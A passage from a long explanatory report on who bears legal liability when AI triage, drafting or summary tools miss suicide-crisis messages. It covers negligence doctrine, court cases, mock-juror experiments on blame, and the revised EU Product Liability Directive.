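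The disagreement may come partly from treating a warning as if it were a treatment. A doctor who follows a tool's recommendation to use an unproven drug departs from usual care. A flag that a patient is at high risk is information, and competent clinicians already take such information seriously, whether it comes from a relative or a colleague. A counsellor who dismisses a flag without asking the patient another question could therefore fall below the standard of care even now. The counsellor should be in a much stronger position if they ask, find no acute danger and record why they disagreed with the tool.

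Counsellors may be most exposed to liability when they recognise a danger but then defer to an AI that missed it. *Legal liability of physicians and new governance in the AI era* describes a physician in Japan who suspects an abnormality but withdraws the finding because the AI detects none. Japan's health ministry has treated medical AI as a tool since 2018, leaving final responsibility for the diagnosis with the physician. A counsellor who writes "worried about tonight" and then closes the chat because the AI's risk score is low has left evidence that they recognised the danger.

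The table fits some crisis tools better than others. It fits a summary that leaves out a suicide plan, because a competent record would include the plan. Approving the summary resembles the seventh case, in which the counsellor follows wrong advice that departs from usual care. But a tool that ranks a queue does so before any counsellor makes a choice, so a claim over the wait would have to be made against the service or supplier.

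The table also covers only the harm of doing too little. If the tool wrongly recommends hospital and the counsellor has the patient taken there against their will, the patient may sue over the detention. Usual care is not always clear either. Two competent clinicians can disagree about whether a patient should go home, and a court may find both choices reasonable.

### Could it become negligent not to use AI?

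English courts start from *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), which held that a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts what they did. *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997) added that the accepted practice must have a logical basis. Doctors can therefore rely on common practice, but a court can reject a practice that new evidence has made indefensible. Berz notes that courts have already used *Bolitho* to question doctors who did not use an available diagnostic technology.

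American law has relied more heavily on custom, but that may be changing. Mello's slides cite the 2024 Restatement on medical malpractice, an influential summary of the law that courts are free to adopt or ignore. The Restatement defines the standard as the care that similar providers regard as competent, so a clinician can't escape liability just because many others give equally poor care.

In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeal court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tugs carried radios then, but the court held that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a cheap and useful precaution. A family might cite the case to argue that a crisis line should have used a triage tool, even if few other lines did.

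The argument is weak for now. *Augmentation or erosion?* states that failing to use medical AI is not yet negligent. Many American courts also protect doctors who follow the practice of a respectable minority of their profession, so older methods can remain acceptable long after most clinicians have stopped using them. A triage tool is also much harder to trust than a radio that receives a storm warning, because the tool may have been tested only on another service's messages.

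Berz argues that doctors should have a duty to use an AI tool only if their institution has validated and endorsed it and they know enough about it to judge when to rely on it. In her view, better statistics alone are not enough. She also points out that adoption takes a lot of work. The NHS lists 29 compliance steps for introducing AI, 20 of them legally necessary. Her argument concerns software that analyses data, not generative AI, so it applies more directly to triage tools than to tools that write drafts or summaries.

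A duty seems most likely to develop for sorting messages. Suppose most telehealth companies use software to find urgent messages and reply to them within 15 minutes. A company that left urgent messages unread for nine hours would have trouble defending the delay as competent. But it could also solve the problem by hiring more people to read messages, so the duty would be to find urgent messages in time, with AI as one way of doing it.

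In its 2022 guideline on self-harm, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which issues clinical guidance in England, tells staff not to use risk assessment tools and scales to predict whether a patient will later die by suicide. Berz writes that English courts expect a clinician who departs from such a guideline to explain why. A clinician who sends a patient home mainly because of a low score could therefore be in more legal trouble than one who never looked at the score.

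### The service's own fault

A service can be liable even if it did nothing wrong itself. Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for its employees' negligence in the course of their work. Hospitals usually aren't vicariously liable for independent contractors, but some American courts make an exception if the hospital presented the contractor as its own and the patient relied on that. Volunteers can count as employees for this purpose if the service controls how they work, and a crisis line has a lot of control if it trains volunteers, gives them a script and has supervisors watch their chats. In the US, a volunteer could then be immune while the nonprofit is liable for the volunteer's mistake.

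Vicarious liability requires a negligent individual. A service can also be negligent through its own decisions, even if every counsellor did their best. Madeira and colleagues list procurement, local validation, training, workflow, monitoring and escalation as sources of this negligence. They add that a service can negligently use a tool that complies with every regulation.

Mello's slides give the example of an invented hospital where nurses used to screen each patient for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, at the start of every shift. The hospital replaced this routine with software that checked the records every 15 minutes and alerted the nurse when the estimated risk reached 25%. One patient's readings were unusual because of his illness and recent surgery, so the software sent no alert, the nurse noticed too late and he died. Mello asks whether the hospital should have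 told nurses to use the tool only to supplement their old checks, and what it had told them about the tool's performance. A crisis service could make the same mistake by introducing a triage tool and no longer asking staff to skim the unflagged messages.

Buying a tool without testing it locally is probably the easiest fault to avoid. If a service for teenagers skips the test and the tool misses a phrase common among teenagers, the family can argue that testing it on the service's own stored messages would have revealed the problem. If the message was very unusual, that argument would fail on causation, because the test would probably not have revealed the problem.

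A service's contract with its AI supplier can divide the cost of errors between them, but the family can still sue the service. Mello and Guha (2024), in *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI*, advise health organisations to demand details of how the supplier validated the tool and to negotiate who pays for which errors. They think buyers have bargaining power because many developers are competing for their business.

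A lack of cover at night may be easier to prove. Suppose the tool flags a message at 2 a.m., the patient comes to harm at 5 a.m. and the first specialist starts work at 8 a.m. The software's log shows that the service had a warning for three hours before the harm and nobody read it. A service without the tool might have argued that it could not have known. Buying a tool that produces alerts at night without paying anyone to read them can therefore leave a service worse off in court. Switching off the alerts at night would leave the patient in the same danger. The service could instead pay for night staff, or tell patients clearly that nobody reads messages overnight and direct them to a line that is open.

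Fault is harder to assign when a quota leaves counsellors too little time to check AI summaries. Suppose a counsellor handles 16 conversations a shift and needs four minutes to check each summary, or 64 minutes in all. If the service allows one minute for each, the counsellor is 48 minutes short. A counsellor who approves a record without reading it may still be in breach, since they could have refused to sign it or told a supervisor. But the schedule is good evidence against the service, and a court can find both at fault.

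Mello and Guha suggest judging each tool's liability risk by four factors: how likely it is to make errors, how likely someone is to catch them, how much harm they could do, and how likely an injured patient is to win compensation. A tool that ranks suicidal texters could be prone to seriously harmful errors that people are unlikely to catch, yet still look fairly safe for the service legally, because families have such trouble proving duty and causation. A service that considered only its legal risk could therefore spend less on safety than the danger to texters justifies.

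### What courts have decided so far

As of early December 2026, no published court decision appears to involve an AI triage, drafting or summary tool that a counsellor or clinician used with someone at risk of suicide. No pending lawsuit of this kind has come to light either. People have sued over consumer chatbots, however, and CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice* (2026) reports one such case.

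Claims about clinicians' use of AI have begun to arrive in England. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites a September opinion article by Sokol, which reported that NHS Resolution, the body that handles negligence claims against the health service, had received its first claims in which AI may have played a part. The review does not say whether any involved mental health. Claims can settle without a judgment, so the first claim over a missed crisis may never produce a public ruling.

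For now, the closest guidance comes from cases about other medical software. Mello and Guha reviewed 803 court cases and studied 51 decisions on physical injuries that involved AI or other software, not all of them in medicine. They found that patients and families struggle in court when they can't identify a specific design defect, and that courts don't seem to distinguish AI from ordinary software. If courts treat them alike, even cases about simple programs could influence a ruling on a triage tool.

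In *Skounakis v. Sotillo* (New Jersey, 2018), a woman died after a doctor prescribed an unusual combination of weight-loss drugs, and her husband sued the doctor and the company whose software had allegedly endorsed it. The trial court dismissed the case because his medical expert knew nothing about software. The appeal court reversed the dismissal, reasoning that a physician could say whether the drugs were suitable without explaining how the program worked. *Malpractice by a Computerized Decision-Support Tool?* (Weiss, 2018) notes that the court did not decide whether a program has its own standard of care. Even so, the ruling could help a bereaved family, because a clinician who did not know how a tool had scored a message could still testify that it plainly needed an urgent reply.

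*Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation*, which the Alabama Supreme Court decided in 2023, is closer to a missed crisis because the software labelled a man's results as normal. The 29-year-old went to a clinic for a heart check after his father died of an inherited heart defect. The clinic tested him and sent the data to HeartWise, whose software reported that his heart ultrasound was in the normal range. A nurse practitioner told him, in effect, that he was healthy. He died of an inherited heart condition less than three weeks later.

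The court rejected his widow's negligence claim against HeartWise. Its contract left final decisions about patients to the clinic, and she had no evidence that HeartWise had entered the data wrongly or used inaccurate criteria. Her own cardiology expert blamed the clinic, because the screening programme was meant for people in their fifties. A crisis service that used a tool built for adults on messages from children could face the same criticism.

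Her negligence claim against the clinic and its doctors survived for a procedural reason. The trial court should not have dismissed it, because the defendants had never asked for that. Mello and Guha describe the claim as going to trial on the allegation that the doctors should have questioned the software's result. The Supreme Court did not decide whether trusting that result was negligent, which is the question a counsellor would most want answered.

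In *Ruby Lowe v. Cerner Corporation* (2022), a patient suffered brain damage after he did not receive the continuous oxygen monitoring his surgeon intended. Boranian (2022) explains on the Drug and Device Law blog that the surgeon chose "once" and "daily" from the ordering software's menus, and the software then defaulted to 10 a.m. each day. The confirmation screen correctly showed that time. The trial court ruled for the software company, but the Fourth Circuit sent the case to trial by two votes to one.

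Becker's Hospital Review's *Oracle Cerner ordered to stand trial in brain damage lawsuit* reports that the majority held that a jury could find two design defects in the software, and that an injury can have more than one legal cause. The opinion is unpublished, so it does not bind later courts. But by the same reasoning, a service that gave a counsellor 30 seconds to check an AI summary would not automatically escape liability because the counsellor missed a gap in it.

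## Whom do patients and jurors blame?

After a missed crisis, the family decides whom to complain about or sue, and if an American case goes to trial, a jury may have to divide the fault. Surveys and experiments suggest that both the family and the jury would probably blame the counsellor first.

Benda, Desai and colleagues surveyed 500 American adults in September 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out, for *Patient Perspectives on AI for Mental Health Care* (2024). One question asked them to imagine that a mental health professional and a computer program were treating them together and a medical error occurred, such as a wrong diagnosis. Most (412, or 82.4%) held the professional responsible, while 30 (6%) chose the company that made the program and 20 (4%) the hospital or clinic that bought it. A second question described a doctor who followed a program's wrong suggestion and prescribed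 a drug with bad side effects, and 408 people (81.6%) blamed the doctor. Only one person chose "no one" in the first case and 19 did in the second, although philosophers worry about harms for which nobody is to blame.

A third question asked who "has checked" the program for safety before a hospital starts using it. The company came first with 45.8%, followed by the professional with 27% and the hospital or clinic with 14.6%. Benda and colleagues present these answers as views on who is responsible for making sure a program is safe. Given the question's wording, though, the answers may reflect what people assume happens more than what they think should happen.

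People can blame the professional for an error and still expect the company to test its program, just as they can blame a driver for a crash and still expect the car maker to test the brakes. But the driver deserves less blame if the brakes failed, and the survey's respondents didn't know whether a bad program or a careless professional had caused the error. Without that information, most chose the human who was treating them, as the idea of a moral crumple zone would predict.

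The survey probably understates how many people would give the company some of the blame. People could select every answer that applied, yet the counts for each question add up to exactly 500, so everyone seems to have given only one. In a survey of 204 cancer doctors who could name several parties, 90.7% held AI developers responsible for legal problems arising from AI, 47.1% physicians and 43.1% hospitals, according to *Perspectives of Oncologists on the Ethical Implications of Using Artificial Intelligence*. Earlier surveys summarised in *From Assistance to Autonomy* show the same division, with the public mostly blaming physicians and physicians more often blaming developers and institutions.

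Doctors have an interest in that answer, but they also know how little they can check. Only 27.9% of the cancer doctors felt confident they could tell how representative a model's data were. Among the public, 27% believed the professional had checked the program's safety.

Interviews give some idea of why patients focus on the professional. In *Indecision on the use of artificial intelligence in healthcare*, patients described AI as an instrument, and one said that responsibility remains "with the one who is holding the knife in his hands". This reasoning fits a tool that drafts messages for a counsellor to send, but not one that sorts the queue. Most of the patients interviewed for *A qualitative interview study investigating patient, health professional, and developer perspectives*, however, were mainly concerned about who would help them if a prediction was wrong or caused distress.

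Mental health clinicians expect to be blamed. In the focus groups for *Risks to the clinician of risk management*, a study that did not concern AI, clinicians spoke of the backlash they would feel if a patient died by suicide, and of big meetings where "we were told we'd failed". The clinicians didn't discuss what their organisations might have contributed.

### Physicians who reject the AI's advice

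The eight-case scheme by Price and colleagues implies that a physician who gives usual care is fairly safe from liability, whatever the software recommends. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested whether potential jurors would agree. In March 2020, the researchers showed American adults a story about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the usual dose of a chemotherapy drug or five times that dose, and her physician accepted or rejected the advice. Each participant read one of the four versions, all of which ended in harm, and rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision. The researchers analysed 1,356 responses after removing about a third of the sample, mostly people who had failed comprehension checks.

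Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 with 1,202 American adults. The table gives the average ratings from both studies. A higher rating means participants judged the decision more reasonable, so the risk of liability is lower.

| AI recommended | Physician | Patient received | Rating in 2020 | Rating in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual dose | Accepted | Usual dose | 5.77 | 5.45 |
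| Usual dose | Rejected | Unusual dose | 3.87 | 4.74 |
| Unusual dose | Accepted | Unusual dose | 5.09 | 5.16 |
| Unusual dose | Rejected | Usual dose | 4.55 | 5.03 |

In 2020, physicians who followed the AI's advice scored on average 1.2 points higher than those who rejected it. Giving the usual dose raised scores by only 0.7 points.

A counsellor who overrides an unusual but correct warning and follows normal practice most resembles the physician who rejected the AI's advice and gave the usual dose. In 2020 that physician scored half a point lower than one who followed the AI's advice to give an unusual dose, but in 2023 there was no clear difference between them. Jurors who think this way would give usual care less weight than the law traditionally has.

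By 2023 the average penalty for rejecting the AI had shrunk to 0.4 points. People may have grown more used to software that makes mistakes, but the second study also had participants from a different panel and a differently worded question.

Tacconelli and colleagues put the same story to 248 German physicians, because German courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint. The physicians were more lenient than the American public, but they too gave their lowest rating, 5.31, to the colleague who rejected advice to give the usual dose. A colleague who accepted that advice received 6.03.

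### Radiologists who miss what the AI found

An alert about a texter is more like a finding on a scan than a recommended dose. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment, published in the journal NEJM AI, in which Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 members of the public to act as jurors. They considered two invented lawsuits against radiologists, one over a missed brain bleed and one over a missed abnormality in the chest. The researchers randomly varied whether the radiologist had used AI, whether the AI had found the problem and whether participants learned its error rate. In the brain bleed case, the share who sided with the patient was:

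- just over 56% when the story didn't mention AI
- 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed
- about a third when the AI had also missed it and participants knew how often its all-clear results were wrong
- nearly three-quarters when the AI had found the bleed

Support for the radiologist therefore fell by almost 20 people in every 100 when the AI made the correct finding, but rose by only about 6 in every 100 when the AI made the same mistake as the radiologist.

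Participants who knew the AI's error rate were also more forgiving of radiologists who had contradicted it. Bernstein suggests that people tend to think of AI as magic until someone tells them it makes mistakes. That plausibly explains why they forgave a radiologist who disagreed with the AI, but it explains less well why blame fell to a third when both had missed the bleed, since unreliable software should be a poor excuse. Perhaps participants saw that the AI's all-clear results were rarely wrong and concluded that this bleed must have been very hard to spot.

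The same team then tested whether the radiologist's workflow mattered. All 282 participants read that the AI had correctly flagged a bleed on the scan but the radiologist had found none. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) sided with the patient, according to *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*. When the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the result, 74 of 140 (52.9%) did. That is close to the 56% in the no-AI version of the first experiment, although the participants were different.

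Lawton and colleagues pointed out that deciding before seeing the software's answer doesn't help a clinician choose when the two disagree. But it may make the choice easier to defend. The experiment can't show whether participants cared that the radiologist had looked first without AI or just that the radiologist had looked twice. AJMC (2026) adds that nobody knows whether a second reading would help when the AI misses the problem too.

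### A counsellor who dismisses a correct alert

No published mock-juror experiment appears to have tested how jurors respond to an AI alert about suicide risk. Benda and colleagues came closest when they asked people to imagine that, before any harm had occurred, a doctor found no mental health problem but a program that is right about 80% of the time found one. Of the respondents, 53% said the disagreement would make them question the doctor's assessment, and only 17% said it would not affect their trust.

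Suppose a tool flags a texter, the counsellor talks with them and judges them safe, and the texter dies that night. The experiments suggest that jurors would judge the counsellor more harshly than if there had been no tool. They would probably be less harsh if the counsellor had recorded their own assessment before seeing the flag. A crisis line could use the tool's score to order the queue but hide it from the counsellor until they had asked the standard questions about suicide. But a counsellor who knows about a flag may ask those questions sooner, so a line should test how hiding the score affects texters before doing it to protect staff.

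The percentages from radiology don't carry over to counselling, because people can go back to a scan and check that the bleed was there when the radiologist looked. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who observed that once someone points out an abnormality, jurors can see it for themselves and struggle to excuse a trained radiologist for missing it.

Suicide risk is a probability, and it can change within hours. A flag may mean a risk of only about 3%, as it did on average in the Vanderbilt trial, but after a death the flag will look like a firm prediction.

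Some missed crises are more like a missed bleed, because jurors can see what was overlooked. They can read the text in which someone told a counsellor they were "tired of being alive", or see that a summary left out a suicide plan. The radiology results are therefore a better guide to how jurors would treat overlooked words than to how they would treat a judgement made after a careful conversation.

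*"Magical Thinking," Suicide, and Malpractice Litigation* explains that, after a patient's suicide, courts consider whether the clinician assessed the risk thoroughly and whether the precautions were adequate for the risk they found. A counsellor can meet both tests and still have a client who dies. Judges and jurors, who know about the death, may conclude that it was predictable. *Hindsight May Compromise Expert-Witness Objectivity* reports that psychiatrists can make the same mistake when they assess malpractice cases, although forensic experience seems to protect against it. In all the AI experiments, participants were told that harm had occurred, so the results can't show how much of the blame came from hindsight.

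Jurors may also disagree about what the counsellor should have done. Tobia and colleagues told participants which dose was usual, but suicide risk assessment has no such simple standard. *Probable Standards of Care for Suicide Risk Assessment* (Obegi, 2017) proposed likely standards, partly to keep expert witnesses' personal biases out of their testimony.

Error rates could help a counsellor as they helped the radiologists, but much would depend on which rate jurors heard. On Cerebral's published figures, about one in 7,000 messages that its detector left unflagged was a crisis, and the detector missed about one crisis in 40. A lawyer defending someone who had trusted the tool would quote the first number, and the family's lawyer would quote the second. A counsellor who had dismissed a flag would want jurors to know what share of flags were false, which was about a third at Cerebral and 82%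 in the Copenhagen trial of cardiac arrest alerts.

### Where the software's share of the blame goes

Some jurors may want to blame the software itself, which the law doesn't allow. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave 199 American mock jurors stories about harm from generative AI, such as a voice-cloning scam and the loss of a business's data. None of the stories involved crisis care. Of the 190 people in the main analysis, 69 (36%) assigned some fault to the AI in at least one story. The researchers then explained that an AI system isn't a legal person and asked everyone to divide the fault again among the company that provided the AI, the person who used it and the victim.

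One participant first gave 10% to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. The participant later raised the victim's share to 25% and the user's to 45%, and cut the company's to 30%. The company would have had 55% if it had taken over the AI's share.

In 71 (73%) of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI, the company took on less than the AI's full share of the blame. Some participants may have scaled up everyone's share in proportion. After allowing for that, Nguyen and colleagues still found that blame had moved to the user or the victim in 26 of 95 answers (27%).

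In a lawsuit over a missed crisis, the user would be the counsellor and the victim would be the texter. If jurors behaved the same way, they would direct some of their anger at the tool towards the counsellor and some towards the texter who had died. Any fault assigned to the texter can reduce the family's damages, as it did in *Reeves*.

When these mock jurors thought one party had more of a duty or ability to prevent the harm than another, they gave that party at least as much fault in 84% of comparisons. The people who answered the mental health survey knew nothing about how the clinic had tested or staffed its program. A jury that learned a service had left its alerts unread overnight might put much of the blame on the service rather than the counsellor.

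### From blame to a verdict

Mock jurors usually answer alone, after reading a page or so, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and argue with one another. Tacconelli and colleagues also told participants that the physician's decision had caused the harm, but causation is often the hardest thing to prove after a suicide. In *Pediatrics Cool Care v. Thompson* (2022), a Texas jury held a physician and a physician assistant responsible for a patient's suicide. The state's Supreme Court overturned the verdict because the evidence did not show that proper care would have prevented the death.

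Most malpractice claims settle before trial, but Tobia and colleagues note that the likely verdict influences the settlement. Even a mistaken belief about what jurors think could therefore affect how much a family receives.

In many countries, judges decide these cases without a jury. *The role of forensic and legal systems in suicide prevention* found 20 Israeli rulings between 1985 and 2023 on suicides and suicide attempts by psychiatric patients, and the patients or their families won 12 of them. But 14 of the 20 events took place on inpatient units, where staff have far more control over a person's surroundings than a counsellor on a text line.

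The person whom the public blames may also be someone the family can't successfully sue, such as an American volunteer with legal immunity.

Attitudes will probably change as more clinicians use AI. Sara Gerke, one of the three scholars behind the eight-case scheme, told Medical Economics (2025) that jurors may come to see following an AI's recommendation as reasonable, even when it departs from usual care. In *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software*, an NHS study of software that prioritises chest X-rays, patients predicted that people would become less tolerant of errors as their confidence in the tool grew. The radiologists were at first wary of disagreeing with the software but soon became comfortable overriding it. If Gerke is right, jurors may become less willing to forgive clinicians for overriding AI while clinicians are getting used to doing so.

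## When does the software supplier answer?

A family with little chance of winning against a volunteer or a service may still have a claim against the supplier. They could sue it for negligence, but they would need to show what its developers did carelessly, and the supplier holds most of the evidence. They could also sue under product liability law, which makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by defective products. In its strict form, the injured person doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. If a kettle explodes in normal use because of a defect, its maker is liable even if it took every reasonable precaution.

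### Three kinds of defect

American law divides defects into three kinds, and a crisis tool could have any of them.

A design defect is a flaw in the plan, so every copy has it. Suppose a supplier sells a triage tool with a word filter like Cerebral's, and the list lacks "tired of being alive". In many states the family would have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the harm. Adding a phrase takes almost no work, so this claim looks fairly strong. The family would have a harder time arguing that the supplier should have set a lower threshold, because that would also have raised more false alarms.

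A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own design, such as a crack in one bottle out of thousands. The category fits software poorly because copies of a program are identical, but a faulty update comes close. Suppose a summary tool is designed to read whole conversations, and an update makes it stop after the first hour. The family would only need to show that the tool no longer worked as its maker intended, without proposing a better design.

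A warning defect is a failure to tell users about a risk they had no good way to discover. For example, a supplier might test its tool only on adults, then sell it to a service for teenagers without disclosing this. The family still loses on causation if a warning would not have changed how the service used the tool.

Only a manufacturing defect makes the supplier liable regardless of fault. When an American court decides whether a design was reasonable or a warning adequate, it considers much the same things as in a negligence case. So for most missed crises, a product liability claim is harder to prove than it might seem.

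### The revised EU directive

European Union law applies one test of defectiveness to all three. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the revised Product Liability Directive, replaces a 1985 law that left it unclear whether software was a product. The new directive covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026.

Suppose a German clinic for young people buys a newly released triage tool in January 2027. A 17-year-old patient writes that she is tired of being alive. The tool ranks the message as routine, and nobody reads it until the next day. By then she has attempted suicide and survived with lasting injuries.

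The tool is a product whether the clinic installs it or pays a subscription to use it online. The recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the articles) in the European Union's adopted text (2024) add that the provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. If the supplier built the tool on another company's language model and a defect in the model made the tool defective, the patient can claim from that company too. If the supplier is outside the EU, she can also claim from the tool's importer.

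Her injuries are a kind of damage the directive covers. The directive also covers "medically recognised damage to psychological health", which according to the recitals must affect the person's general health and potentially require treatment. A frightening night without a reply would not be enough by itself. If her mother develops post-traumatic stress disorder, the mother can claim only where national law allows relatives to do so. Discrimination alone doesn't count either, so patients whose dialect the tool handles badly can claim under the directive only if they suffer a kind of damage it lists.

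The patient must then show that the tool did not provide the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider foreseeable use, the needs of the intended users and, for a product meant to prevent damage, such as the smoke alarm mentioned in the recitals, whether it failed to do so. A triage tool is similar, so it isn't enough for the supplier to say that its software never hurt anyone. But nobody can reasonably expect software to recognise every suicidal message the way they expect a smoke alarm to go off in a burning room. A court might have to decide how many misses are acceptable, and there is no agreed figure. This patient's words were so plain that a court could perhaps find a defect without setting a figure.

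The recitals also limit how much a supplier can rely on warnings. Listing a product's dangers doesn't make a defective product safe, and foreseeable use includes mistakes people make when they lose concentration. A supplier that tells counsellors to check every AI summary should therefore expect that some won't do so late in a shift.

### What the patient has to prove

The patient has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Once she has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the supplier to disclose relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate. This could include the score her message received, the threshold and the results of any tests on teenagers' messages. The supplier may have to present this evidence in a form she can understand, although the court can protect the supplier's trade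 secrets.

These rules apply to the parties in the case, so if she sues only the supplier, national law decides whether she can obtain the clinic's records of who opened the message and when.

The court presumes that the tool was defective if any of these is true:

- The supplier failed to disclose evidence that it had to disclose.
- The tool broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm. Rules on keeping logs can count.
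- The tool obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use and caused the damage.

The recitals' example of an obvious malfunction is an exploding glass bottle. A triage tool that crashed and marked every waiting message as safe might also qualify.

Once the patient has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if such defects typically cause damage of that kind. If the technology is so complex that proof is excessively difficult, for example because she would have to explain how an AI system works internally, she needs to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The supplier can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

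The presumptions help more with opaque software than with uncertainty about whether a suicide attempt could have been prevented. The supplier could still argue that this attempt would probably have happened even with a prompt reply, and no disclosure about the software would settle that dispute.

The supplier also escapes liability if it proves that the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge accessible at the time, not just its own, could not have revealed the defect. This defence would be weak here, because a clinician could have suggested the missing phrase. The supplier also cannot argue that a defect appeared only after the sale if it came from an update under the supplier's control, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the tool safe. A missing update might include a failure to revise a word list as teenagers' slang changes, though the recitals discuss missing updates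 mainly as a cybersecurity problem.

If a clinician had also opened the message and skimmed past the crucial words, the supplier would still owe the patient full compensation, and would have to use national law to recover a share from the clinic. The patient's own fault can reduce her damages, but the directive doesn't specify whether a suicidal act counts as fault. An English court halved the damages for it in *Reeves*, but another court could decide differently for a seriously ill 17-year-old.

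### When the service is the manufacturer, or nobody is

A service that develops a tool for its own use can count as the manufacturer. A European company that built its own message detector, as Cerebral did, could therefore face strict liability for the software as well as negligence claims over its staff. The directive requires a commercial activity, and a charity might argue that its helpline isn't one. But the directive covers products supplied free of charge, and its recitals include products made for publicly funded services.

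A service that buys a tool can also become its manufacturer by changing it substantially. Adjusting the threshold within a range the supplier planned for probably doesn't count as a substantial change. Retraining the tool to assess children instead of adults might count, if the supplier's risk assessment did not foresee that use and the change made harm more likely.

Free and open-source software is exempt from the directive unless someone develops or supplies it as a commercial activity, and the recitals generally treat supply by nonprofits as non-commercial. Suppose a European helpline used software like Aselo, the open-source system from the nonprofit Tech Matters. If the helpline received it free of charge, a texter harmed by it might have no manufacturer to claim from. The directive would probably apply if the nonprofit charged for it.

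### Which countries are ready

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. By August, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so, according to *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), an update from the international law firm Reed Smith. Twelve more countries had drafts, while Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress.

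Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). The German rules will cover apps, software and AI from 9 December (Nicolas, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, 2026). Five days before the deadline, Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). Other countries may have finished since the August count. Northern Ireland must also meet the deadline (CMS, *Transposition Time*).

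In a country that misses the deadline for putting the directive into national law, a patient generally can't enforce it against a private supplier. Judges there must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but that may limit what they can do if the law was written for physical goods.

National laws will still differ in some ways after every country has acted. Covington (2025), another law firm, reports in an update from August 2026 that Finland's draft leaves out the defence for undiscoverable defects, while Germany, the Netherlands and several others keep it. The Dutch draft also doesn't expressly require psychological harm to be medically recognised.

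Tools already on the market stay under the old rules, so the directive will apply to many crisis services only gradually. A tool counts as new once it is substantially modified, even if the change comes through an update or because the AI keeps learning in use. A supplier that replaces the model inside an old triage tool may therefore bring the tool under the new rules.

### The AI Liability Directive

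Strict liability for products doesn't help a patient if the tool was sound but the clinic used it badly, for example by leaving its alerts unread. The claimant then has to prove fault. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make such claims easier, and withdrew it in 2025.

It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems. It would also have created a presumption about causation. Suppose the clinic had a legal duty to follow the supplier's instructions and ignored one about monitoring the tool. If the patient proved this breach, and the breach was reasonably likely to have affected how the tool ranked her message, the court could have presumed that it did. She would still have had to prove that the ranking led to her injury.

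The loss may be smaller for crisis work than it appears, because the proposal's recitals excluded harm from a human decision when the AI had only supplied information or advice. That would probably have ruled out many cases where a counsellor read a score and then judged wrongly. The proposal would have been more useful in cases where a tool ordered the queue before any human was involved.

Without it, patients who blame a clinic's or supplier's carelessness depend on national law. Madeira and colleagues point out that standards of evidence vary between countries, so the same mistake could lead to compensation in one and nothing in another. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October debate in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament were still calling for new liability rules. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member,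 replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. But that law regulates AI in advance and doesn't compensate people after harm.

### Is software a product in America?

American courts disagree about whether software is a product. The 1998 Restatement on product liability defines a product as tangible personal property but allows other things to count if they are similar enough.

*Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991) concerned two people who became seriously ill after relying on a book about wild mushrooms. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product, but suggested that software that fails to do what it was designed for might be one. A crisis tool resembles both the book and the software, because it is a program whose output is information.

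*Rodgers v. Christie* (2020) is closer to crisis triage. A New Jersey court released a man before trial after using a tool that estimated his risk of reoffending or failing to appear. Days later he allegedly killed a young man, whose mother sued the foundation behind the tool. The federal appeal court held that the tool was not a product under state law, because the foundation had not distributed it commercially and because it provided information and recommendations.

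A supplier of suicide-risk scores would certainly cite that case. The family could reply that this supplier sold its tool, and that software that orders a queue does more than advise, because it determines who waits. The family could also cite the *Cerner* case, in which a federal appeal court let a jury consider design defects in hospital software. Some courts now separate a program's design from the ideas it expresses, as a federal court in Florida did in a 2025 ruling on a consumer chatbot.

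### The professional in between

Makers of prescription drugs and many medical devices have another defence, called the learned intermediary rule. They generally have to warn only the doctor, who then decides what is right for the patient. An AI supplier could argue that it properly warned a clinic's psychiatrist and left the decision to her. HeartWise succeeded with a similar argument, relying on a contract that left final decisions to the clinic.

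This defence is weaker in crisis work. It mainly concerns warnings, so it doesn't excuse a bad design. It also assumes that the person between the software and the texter has the training to understand the warning and the freedom to act on it. An unlicensed volunteer who sees only the next chat in the queue has neither. And if the tool puts a texter at the back of the queue, no professional reviews that decision before the texter has to wait.

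Two bills introduced in the US Senate in 2025 would change AI developers' liability in opposite ways. Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would protect developers from many civil claims when professionals such as doctors use their products to serve clients. In return, developers would have to publish how the products work and where they fail. This protection might cover a supplier that sells a tool to a clinic but not one that sells the same tool to a volunteer line. The AI LEAD Act, from Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would define AI systems as products and let injured people bring federal claims over defective designs and inadequate warnings.

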